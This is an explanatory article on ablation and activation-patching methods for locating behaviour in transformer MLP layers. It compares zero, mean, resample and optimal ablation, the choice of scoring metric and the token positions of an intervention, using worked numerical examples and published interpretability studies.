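# Ablation and activation patching for locating behaviour in transformer MLP layers

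## What an MLP layer writes and how an intervention on it is scored

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour. In both, a researcher overwrites one of the network's internal values while the network runs and measures how the output changes. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network through the computations of its parts. Researchers use them mainly on transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) states that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and reports much less success in understanding them than in understanding attention.

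*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model should continue with "Paris". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the logit of "Paris" should be the highest. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 MLP layers, and GPT-2 XL has 48. An experiment to find which layers make the model answer "Paris" produces one number per layer, and that number depends on exactly what the experimenter replaces and how they measure the change.

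### The residual stream and its two kinds of write

At every token position a transformer carries a running vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer then adds a vector of the same length. That added vector is the layer's write. A block consists of one attention layer and one MLP layer, and numbering starts at zero, so MLP0 is the first MLP layer. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, give the update for block $\ell$ in two lines:

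$$\tilde r_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(r_\ell))$$

$$r_{\ell+1} = \tilde r_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde r_\ell))$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the stream that enters the block, and Norm is a rescaling step. Attention reads the normalised stream and adds its write to the stream. The MLP layer then reads the updated stream, so its own write may depend on what attention added.

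Since every step is an addition, the stream after the last of $L$ blocks is the embedding plus all the writes:

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention write and $m_\ell$ the MLP write of block $\ell$. The model normalises this sum once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which converts the vector into logits. A write stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints of such cancelling: some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which may delete the information they read.

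Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads, and the write of one head at position $i$ is

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. An MLP layer has no sum over positions. It applies the same function at each position separately:

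$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ map the normalised stream vector to inputs for the layer's neurons, which typically number four times the stream's dimensions. The nonlinearity $f$ is applied to each neuron's input (in GPT-2 it is GELU, a smooth curve that maps negative inputs to values close to zero), and the output weights $W_{\text{out}}$ project the result back to the size of the stream. The biases $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are learned constants. The layer therefore writes a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, each scaled by its neuron's activity, plus $b_{\text{out}}$, which is the same for every prompt. Many newer models, including Qwen2.5, use a gated variant in which a second linear map of $x$ multiplies the neuron activities. This variant also works on one position at a time.

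In the Eiffel Tower prompt, therefore, an MLP layer at the position of "Tower" can respond to the whole name only if an attention layer has already copied information about "Eiffel" to that position.

### What normalisation does to a write

The Norm step in GPT-2 is LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

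Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of the stream vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights applied to each entry. RMSNorm, the version in Qwen2.5, does not subtract the mean. Everything in the formula except the division by $\sigma$ is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, and a researcher can fold both into the neighbouring weights.

Because of the division by $\sigma$, the length of a write is a poor guide to its importance. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that stream vectors often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers, so a write of a given length shifts what a late layer reads far less than what an early layer reads. Later layers also tend to produce longer writes. Ranking the MLP layers by the length of their writes would mix these trends with any real contribution to "Paris".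 An intervention avoids this problem by measuring the output.

Because of normalisation, changing one component's write also changes $\sigma$, which rescales everything that later layers read. Some methods ignore this change and hold $\sigma$ at its recorded value. Baroni and colleagues tested that shortcut on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 text sequences. They compared its estimates with the heads' true direct effect, the part of an effect that reaches the output without passing through later layers. The estimates were off by about 49% of the average true effect, and the error vanished in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. An intervention that reruns the model from the altered layer onwards recomputes $\sigma$ and so avoids this error.

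The two update equations describe a pre-norm transformer, which *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) treats as the modern standard. The original transformer was post-norm. It normalised the stream after each addition, so later steps rescale earlier writes and the stream is no longer a plain sum of them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a post-norm chess-playing network, notes that where normalisation is placed affects which interpretability techniques apply.

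The peri-norm arrangement normalises both a layer's input and its output. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) gives its formula as $y = x + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it. In these models, the write is the vector after the second normalisation. Doubling the MLP layer's output before that step changes almost nothing, because the normalisation divides out the factor of two. Srivastava and Kanan also describe recent designs that split the stream into several parallel ones or replace the plain sum with a learned weighting. For those designs, a researcher has to redefine what counts as a write before replacing one.

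### Replacing a write

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write $M_A(x, a)$ for the output of the model $M$ on input $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$ instead of its normal value $A(x)$. The rest of the model runs as usual. If $A$ is the write of MLP layer $\ell$, the stream that leaves the block becomes $\tilde r_\ell + a$. Earlier contributions to the stream stay the same, and every later layer computes its write from the altered stream. The resulting change in the output is the total effect of the replacement, which includes both the vector's direct contribution to the logits and the changes it causes in later layers.

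Ablation and activation patching are both cases of $M_A(x, a)$, with different choices of $x$ and $a$. In an ablation, $x$ is the ordinary prompt and $a$ is zero, an average, or the layer's value on an unrelated input. In activation patching, $a$ is the layer's value on a chosen contrasting prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The experimenter can put the Colosseum value into the Eiffel Tower run or the reverse. The run on the prompt that shows the behaviour is called the clean run, and the run on the contrasting prompt is called the corrupted run.

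In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) sort the common techniques by these same choices of source and destination. Guo and colleagues run a swap and a deletion on the same write of the same prompt, so any difference between the two results must come from the replacement vector.

The choice of $A$ also affects what an experiment can locate. *Test, then Route* (2026) patches the whole residual stream vector at one layer, which replaces everything that all earlier layers have written at that position. This can show at what depth the decisive information is present, but it cannot separate the effect of an MLP layer from that of the attention layer beside it. Separating them requires $A$ to be a single write.

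### Three scores

The output of an intervention is a full set of logits, and a score reduces it to one number. The logit difference compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

For a patch into the corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda normalise it as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

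so that 0 means no movement and 1 means full recovery. Results usually fall between the two, though nothing forces them to. For an intervention on the clean run, the natural counterpart is the fraction of the clean logit difference that disappears.

The probability of the answer is the softmax of its logit: $e$ raised to that logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. The third score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares entire distributions:

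$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \| P) = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v) \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the altered run gives every token $v$ the same probability as the clean run, and a patch scores well if it lowers the divergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary has only three tokens and the runs give the following logits.

| Run | Paris | Rome | London | Logit difference | Normalised | Probability of "Paris" | KL from clean |
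|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| Corrupted, one MLP write patched | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.77 |
| Corrupted, two MLP writes patched | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Corrupted, patch that flattens the output | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

With one write patched, the logit difference is 3 − 5 = −2. Its normalised value is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. The probability of "Paris" is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^5 + e^3)$ = 20.1 / 188.6, or about 0.11.

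Each patched write in this example adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", so each moves the logit difference by the same quarter of the distance. The probability rises by 9 percentage points for one write and by a further 36 for the other, only because the second addition starts from a higher base. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference largely because writes add up in the residual stream and, apart from normalisation, in the logit difference too. The logit difference is also the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5, which means that the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

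A layer that raises the logits of all cities equally leaves the logit difference between Paris and Rome unchanged, so this score is useful for studying why the model picks Paris over Rome, but not why it names a city at all. Probability can also miss a layer that works against the right answer, because "Paris" has a probability of only 0.02 in the corrupted run and the layer can lower it by no more than that. Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability for this reason, and in factual-recall experiments the choice of score has changed where the effects appear.

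As the last row of the table shows, a patch that damages the model and leaves all three tokens equal gets the same logit difference score, 0.50, as a patch that brings "Paris" level with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the individual answers as well. *Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two answer options together still hold at least 30% of the probability. The plain probability score would also reveal the damage in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, because a flat output would give "Paris" almost no probability.

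KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and it measures any change from the clean run, including changes unrelated to Paris. Some tasks need another metric. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses a difference of probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. When many answers are correct, such as any two-digit year above a threshold, the paper sums this difference over sets of tokens.

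### The token position of the intervention

An MLP layer writes a separate vector at every token position, so "the output of MLP layer 5" refers to several vectors. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the final position, here "in". A write at "in" can reach the logits directly, but a write at "Tower" can affect them only if a later attention layer carries it, or something computed from it, to "in". The same layer may therefore matter at one position and not at the other. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer, so replacing its write anywhere except at the final position has no effect on the predicted word.

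Patching can also detect a layer's effect only at positions where the two runs differ. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the opening "The" is identical in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum runs. Patching any layer there gives a score of exactly zero, whatever the layer does, whereas ablating it may still change the answer.

The positions in the two prompts must also correspond. Zhang and Nanda replace the subject with one that has the same number of tokens, which keeps the prompts aligned. Guo and colleagues take the replacement activation from the other prompt's final token and insert it at the original prompt's final token, so the prompts can differ in length.

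Published experiments differ in the token positions at which they intervene. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda patched MLP writes at every position in GPT-2 XL and found that effects at the subject's last token differed from those at its middle tokens. In 2026 Guo and colleagues intervened only at the prompt's final token, in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They describe their results as complementary to work on the subject's tokens, since a layer that scores high at the final token "in" may be doing something quite different from one that scores high at the subject token "Tower".

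## What zero, mean and resample ablation each remove

An ablation runs the model on an ordinary prompt and replaces one component's output with a value that carries no information about that prompt. Li and Janson formalize this condition as statistical independence from the input, and call any method that satisfies it a total ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation all satisfy it, but they replace the layer's output with different vectors, so a layer can appear essential under one method and unimportant under another.

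### The three replacements

Let $A(x)$ be the write of one MLP layer on the prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of prompts chosen by the researcher. In the notation $M_A(x, a)$, which stands for a run on $x$ with the write set to $a$, the three ablations are

$$\text{zero:}\quad M_A(x,\, 0)$$

$$\text{mean:}\quad M_A\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[A(X')]\big)$$

$$\text{resample:}\quad M_A(x,\ A(X')), \quad X' \sim \mathcal{D} \text{ independent of } x$$

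Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros. Mean ablation inserts the layer's average write over $\mathcal{D}$, which is the same vector for every prompt. Resample ablation inserts the layer's write from a run on another prompt, called the donor, which is drawn at random.

Authors use different names for these ablations. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists "pruning" as another name for zero ablation and "random ablation" as another name for resample ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also uses "resample ablation" for activation patching, where the donor is a chosen contrasting prompt. A contrasting donor shares most of its words with the original prompt, so its MLP output still depends on that prompt and the ablation is not total. Adding random noise to an MLP output is not a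 total ablation either, because the original value remains in the sum.

Zeroing the neuron activities in an MLP layer leaves its output bias $b_{\text{out}}$ in place, while zeroing the layer's write removes the bias as well. Mean ablation has the same effect at either place, because the write is a linear function of the neuron activities, so the average activities produce the average write. Averaging the layer's inputs and passing the result through the layer would give a different vector, because the nonlinearity $f$ lies between the inputs and the neuron activities.

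### The mean and the deviation

Any write splits into its average over $\mathcal{D}$ and a remainder that depends on the prompt:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}[A(X)]$$

The deviation $\delta$ averages to zero over $\mathcal{D}$. Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with the donor's deviation $\delta(x')$.

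The mean $\mu$ contains $b_{\text{out}}$ and the neurons' average contribution. Suppose that on prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", a layer raises the logits of all city names by a fixed amount and the correct city's logit further. Over a set of prompts about landmarks in many cities, $\mu$ contains the general boost for cities, and $\delta$ contains the extra boost for "Paris". Miller and colleagues write that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the set and preserve the information that is constant across it. Zero ablation deletes both kinds. Zero and mean ablation are the same when $\mu = 0$.

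### A layer that writes 11 or 9

Suppose an MLP layer writes a single number, 11 on class-A prompts and 9 on class-B prompts, and the two classes are equally common. The readout (everything after the layer) subtracts 10, so the intact model outputs 1 on class A and −1 on class B. The mean $\mu$ is 10, and the deviation $\delta$ from it is +1 on class A and −1 on class B.

| Ablation | Value in place of the write | Output change on class A | Output change on class B | Mean squared change |
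|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 | −9 | (121 + 81) / 2 = 101 |
| Mean | 10 | −1 | +1 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Resample | 11 or 9, equally often | 0 or −2 | 0 or +2 | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

All three ablations destroy the only information the layer carries, which is whether the prompt belongs to class A or class B. Their scores differ by a factor of up to 101 because they treat the constant 10 differently. Under zero ablation, losing this constant accounts for 100 of the 101, because the readout's subtraction depends on it.

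The same pattern holds for every linear readout. Let the layer affect the output through $s = w^\top A(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights, and let $s$ have mean $\bar s$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over $\mathcal{D}$. Any constant that the readout adds appears in both the intact and the ablated output, so it cancels in the difference. For zero ablation the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}[(0 - s)^2] = \sigma^2 + \bar s^{\,2}$$

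For mean ablation it is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar s - s)^2] = \sigma^2$$

For resample ablation, with $s'$ from an independent donor, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[(s' - s)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(s' - \bar s)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s - \bar s)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(s' - \bar s)(s - \bar s)] = 2\sigma^2$$

The last term is zero because the donor is independent of the prompt. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\bar s$ is 10, which gives 101 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample ablation.

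With a linear readout, mean and resample ablation always rank layers in the same order, since one score is twice the other. Zero ablation can reverse that order. For example, a second layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 would score 9 under both zero and mean ablation. The 11-or-9 layer scores 101 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation, so it ranks above the second layer under zero ablation and below it under mean ablation.

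These differences can disappear if the researcher averages a signed score. Suppose a positive output is right on class A and a negative output is right on class B. The logit difference then equals the output on class A and its negative on class B, and in the intact model it is 1 on every prompt. Zero ablation makes it −10 on class A and +10 on class B. Mean ablation makes it 0 on both, and resample ablation makes it 1 or −1 equally often. The average is 0 in all three cases. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports the same kind of cancellation in a method based on resampling: the intervention improved the model on some inputs and harmed it on others, so an incorrect explanation of the model passed the test. Checking the scores of individual prompts reveals the cancellation.

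### Values the layer never produces

Now let the readout be the absolute distance from 10, so the output is $|A(x) - 10|$. The intact model outputs 1 on every prompt. Mean ablation sets the write to 10, which changes every output to 0. Resample ablation sets the write to 11 or 9, so every output stays at 1. Zero ablation changes every output to 10.

A later MLP layer can compute such a readout by adding the activations of only two neurons, one active when the write is above 10 and the other when it is below 10.

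The output of this model does not depend on the class, so the layer's class information does not matter for the output, as resample ablation correctly shows. Mean ablation makes the layer seem important because it inserts 10, a value halfway between 9 and 11 that the layer never writes. The output does change, but only because later neurons are responding to a value they never receive in normal operation.

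The problem is the choice of constant, because fixing the write at 11 for every prompt would leave all outputs unchanged. Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage.

For a readout $f$, mean ablation computes $f(\mathbb{E}[A(X')])$, while averaging the outputs over many resampled donors estimates $\mathbb{E}[f(A(X'))]$. The two agree when $f$ is linear, but they can differ in a real model because later MLP layers are nonlinear.

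Nanda gives a geometric version of the problem, in which a component's activations always lie on a circle around the origin. Their mean is the origin, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation and puts the activation a full radius away from every value the component produces. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found a milder form of this in trained models. Most of the attention neurons it examined had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, which makes zero and mean ablation nearly equivalent. A minority did not, including one in the 2019 model RoBERTa whose activations had two peaks, neither of them at zero. The paper left out MLP neurons because their activation function favours positive values and complicates the analysis, so its results are weak evidence that zero is a natural resting value for an MLP neuron. It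 proposes replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value, which for the 11-or-9 layer would be a value the layer does write.

Mean ablation can also raise or lower a score misleadingly when the mean is a value the model never produces. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research that tests explanations of a model by resampling its activations, describes a model that predicts a higher number when one module is set to its mean, although the module is irrelevant to the prompts under study. If the model's predictions on those prompts are usually too high, mean ablation increases the error and the module looks useful, but if they are usually too low, it reduces the error and the module looks harmful. The appendix recommends resample ablation because it avoids both mistakes.

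Resampling guarantees only that the layer has produced the replacement output on some prompt. The other layers computed the rest of the residual stream from a different prompt, so the combination may never have occurred in the model before.

### Choosing the reference set

The set $\mathcal{D}$ determines which part of the layer's write mean ablation treats as constant and keeps. If every prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ concerns a landmark in Paris, the average write contains the boost for "Paris", and mean ablation leaves the behaviour intact. If the landmarks are in many cities, the average contains a boost for cities in general. An average over ordinary web text would contain little of either boost.

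In the linear case the cost of a particular constant is easy to state. Replacing $s$ with any constant $c$ gives a mean squared change of

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - s)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\bar s - c)^2$$

Zero ablation is the case $c = 0$. In mean ablation, $c$ is the average over a reference set. If that set differs from the prompts under study, the second term measures how far apart the two averages are. Suppose the reference set in the 11-or-9 example contains three class-A prompts for each class-B prompt. Its average is 10.5, and the score rises from 1 to 1.25, although the layer and the test prompts have not changed.

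A researcher can choose which prompts to average over so that mean ablation removes one specific piece of information. Wang and colleagues studied prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". According to Miller and colleagues, they averaged over prompts with the same sentence templates but three different names. No name repeats in those prompts, so the average contains no information about which name occurred twice, but it still contains whatever the component outputs for that kind of sentence. Li and Janson call this counterfactual mean ablation.

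The size of the reference set matters too. An average over $n$ independently drawn prompts differs from the true mean by an error with variance $\sigma^2 / n$, so the expected score is

$$\sigma^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With one prompt this equals the resample score of $2\sigma^2$, and with many prompts it approaches the mean-ablation score of $\sigma^2$. With seven prompts, around the number Wang and colleagues used per template, it is about 14% above $\sigma^2$. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit, the set of components they held responsible for choosing "Mary", by ablating the components outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference survived. They reported 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 and found that the surviving share rose steadily as they enlarged the reference set, and that it was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation.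 Both results are in the direction the formula predicts, although GPT-2 small is not linear and the logit difference is not a squared change.

The results also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average over prompts does not show this spread.

### Averaging over positions

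An MLP layer writes at every token position, so mean ablation can use a separate average for each position or a single average over all of them. Suppose that on every prompt a layer writes 10 at the subject's last token and 0 at the four other tokens. Per-position averages reproduce this pattern, so mean ablation changes nothing. The average over all positions is 2, so using it lowers the output at the subject's last token by 8 and raises it by 2 at each of the others. A single average therefore also removes what the layer writes about a token's place in the sentence.

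Per-position averages make sense only if a position has the same role in every prompt. If "Tower" is the third token of one prompt and "is" is the third token of another, the average for that position mixes a subject with a verb. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) therefore uses prompts of equal length, built from a shared template with words that the model reads as single tokens. For prompts of unequal length, a researcher can average over tokens with the same role, such as the subject's last token or the final token. Batches often contain filler tokens that pad the shorter prompts, and the average should leave these out.

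If every prompt begins with "The", each MLP layer writes the same vector at the first position in every prompt, because later tokens cannot influence it. Per-position mean ablation and resample ablation therefore leave that vector unchanged. Zero ablation removes it, and mean ablation with an average over all positions replaces it with a different vector.

Ablating an MLP layer's output at the first token may affect the rest of the prompt. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and Nanda explains that a special beginning-of-sequence token gives heads a position to attend to when they have nothing to copy. If the layer's output at that token changes, every later head that attends to it reads an altered vector, so an ablation at all positions can do damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Some models, such as OPT, were trained with this token, but GPT-2 was not. Papers should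 therefore state whether the prompts began with it and whether the ablation included the first position.

### Choosing donors

By definition, resample ablation takes its donors from $\mathcal{D}$, but some experiments use other sources. Pochinkov and colleagues tried three for language models: random characters, random tokens, and text generated by a language model. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time when intact. With half of its attention neurons resampled, it scored 27% with random characters, 26% with random tokens and 18% with generated text. With 90% resampled, the scores were 1%, 7% and 4%, so random characters went from the least damaging source to the most damaging. Resampling damaged this model more than zero or mean ablation did, but part of that damage may come from the unusual donors.

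A single donor also gives a noisy score. In the linear 11-or-9 example, the squared change for one prompt is either 0 or 4, depending on which donor the researcher draws. Repeating the run with many donors and averaging the scores brings the result close to 2. Averaging the donors' writes before inserting them would turn the experiment into mean ablation.

When resampling several layers at once, a researcher can use one donor for all of them or a separate donor for each. Suppose two MLP layers each write 5.5 on class A and 4.5 on class B, so their sum is 11 or 9. With a shared donor, the sum is still 11 or 9. With separate donors, it is 10 half of the time, and the readout $|{\rm sum} - 10|$ gives 0 instead of 1. A sum of 10 never occurs in the intact model, even though each individual write does.

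The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats shared and separate donors as tests of slightly different hypotheses. With separate donors, the researcher claims that both the individual activations and the relations between them are irrelevant. By default the method shares one donor among the unimportant inputs of the same component and draws new donors for other components. The appendix's reason for not separating everything is that the inputs should keep at least some of their correlations from training, even if nobody knows exactly which ones matter.

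### Switching a layer off

Researchers can choose an ablation based on what they want to know. Zero ablation shows how the model behaves with the layer switched off. Mean ablation shows whether the model needs the layer's output to vary between prompts, or would do as well with a constant average. Resample ablation shows whether it matters which prompt the output came from.

One argument for zero ablation is that the residual stream is additive, so setting a component's write to zero is equivalent to removing the component from the network. Mean ablation, as García-Carrasco and colleagues point out, is equivalent to leaving a constant bias in its place. Removing one MLP layer from GPT-2 small deletes two matrices of 768 by 3,072 entries, or about 4.7 million weights. Zero ablation also needs no reference set, which leaves the researcher fewer choices that could alter the result, and it can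 detect a contribution that is the same on every prompt. For the task with John and Mary, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the explanation should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is which name the model picks once it is going to output one.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained, so the right answer is known. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it supplies only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. An earlier comparison graded three automatic search methods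 against the zero-ablation answer, even though the methods used or approximated resampling, and all three appeared to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when they were graded against the resample answer and two of them were adjusted to ablate connections instead of whole components.

The main objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value for the layers that read the residual stream. Nanda gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers adapted to its presence during training, so setting it to zero may break the model on every task, even though the activation carries almost no information.

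García-Carrasco and colleagues tested which components GPT-2 small needs to complete three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer". They ablated each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, and removed it permanently if the KL divergence rose by less than a set threshold. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20% of the model, not counting the embedding and unembedding matrices. With mean ablation, they could replace six of the twelve MLP layers and all but three attention heads with constants. The remaining model was 66% smaller and still completed 83.6% of the acronyms correctly. Many components of GPT-2 small therefore contribute mainly a constant to this task, and zero ablation makes them all appear necessary.

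Zero ablation also produced a misleading success on another task in these experiments, where the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. As more components were zeroed, accuracy suddenly jumped to 100%. The authors think the damaged model was probably answering "99" every time, which is always correct.

More recent work still uses zero ablation to test what happens when components are switched off. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of roughly five to ten attention heads in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Zeroing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the larger model, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Zeroing a group of heads linked to trivia questions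 reduced the smaller model to 0% on all four benchmarks. The trivia-linked heads might do something that mathematics requires, or they might supply a constant that the whole model depends on. Mean-ablating them would help distinguish these explanations.

Zero and mean ablation can also look too harmless when a model was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so makes the model robust to this kind of damage. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical, somewhat unrealistic model that normally relies on module M2 but switches to a backup, M3, whenever dropout zeroes M2. If M2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation both trigger the backup, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resample ablation gives the model a plausible but wrong signal from M2, and performance falls. Nanda warns that dropout may make all three ablations unreliable.

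A small effect under mean ablation is limited evidence that a component isn't useful. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue number sequences and mean-ablated attention heads in its middle layer, using averages over 1,000 samples. Mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that the heads' outputs hardly depend on the input and that the heads are comparatively less useful. The small increase supports the first conclusion, though the error did double. It is weak evidence for the second, because mean ablation leaves in place the heads' constant output, which the model may need. Zero-ablating the same heads would test this.

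## Lost information, misleading replacements and the optimal constant

Replacing an MLP layer's output removes whatever information it contained about the prompt, which Li and Janson call deletion. The replacement vector may also give later layers false information, which they call spoofing.

In spoofing, the new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components have written, so that the model behaves as it never did on any training input. Both can happen with the 11-or-9 layer. If the readout subtracts 10, resampling sometimes puts a 9 into a class-A run, and the model answers as if the prompt belonged to class B. If the readout is $|A(x) - 10|$, the mean fits neither class and causes an output that the intact model never produces.

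Li and Janson compare the effects of losing information and replacing it with misleading information, using a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component to distinguish the inputs. The intact model assigns the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed and the rest of the model responds sensibly, each label gets a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the intact output is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. In both cases, the component no longer indicates which input the model received.

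The values of a network's components nearly determine one another, so almost any change to one of them creates a combination the model has never produced. Such a combination does no harm if later layers treat the new value as they would have treated the old one. Researchers often describe the problem as unfamiliar activations, which is therefore too broad. A familiar value can also mislead later layers, as the 9 in a class-A run does.

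### The constant with the lowest loss

To measure lost information, an ablation should add as little spoofing as possible. Li and Janson therefore look for the best performance the model could still reach without the component. For a constant replacement $a$, let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X, a)\big)$$

This is the average divergence between the intact model's output and the output with component $A$ fixed at $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant that makes it smallest:

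$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}} = g(a^*)$$

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. Let $R$ be such a replacement, possibly random. In zero and mean ablation $R$ always has the same value, and in resample ablation it is the component's value on an independent donor. Its expected loss is

$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X, R)) \,\big|\, R\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]$$

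The second equality holds because $R$ is independent of the prompt. Knowing that $R = a$ does not change the distribution of prompts, so the inner average is $g(a)$. Since $g(a) \ge g(a^*)$ for every $a$, the average of $g(R)$ is at least $g(a^*)$, and therefore $\Delta_R \ge \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

Li and Janson attribute the whole excess $\Delta_R - \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ to spoofing, because $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the prompt than $R$ does. The proof holds for any loss function, though the optimal constant may differ between losses. It does not cover a donor that depends on the prompt, such as a copy of the prompt with one name changed. Such a donor's value can still contain useful information, so its loss may be lower than $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

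There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real transformer, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the mean, run batches of prompts with the current constant in place, and adjust the constant, but not the model's weights, to reduce the divergence from the intact model's outputs. When they ablate single components, they fit a separate constant for each token position within the length of the shortest prompt and one shared constant for all later positions. Gradient descent may stop short of the true minimum, so a fitted constant gives only an upper bound on $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

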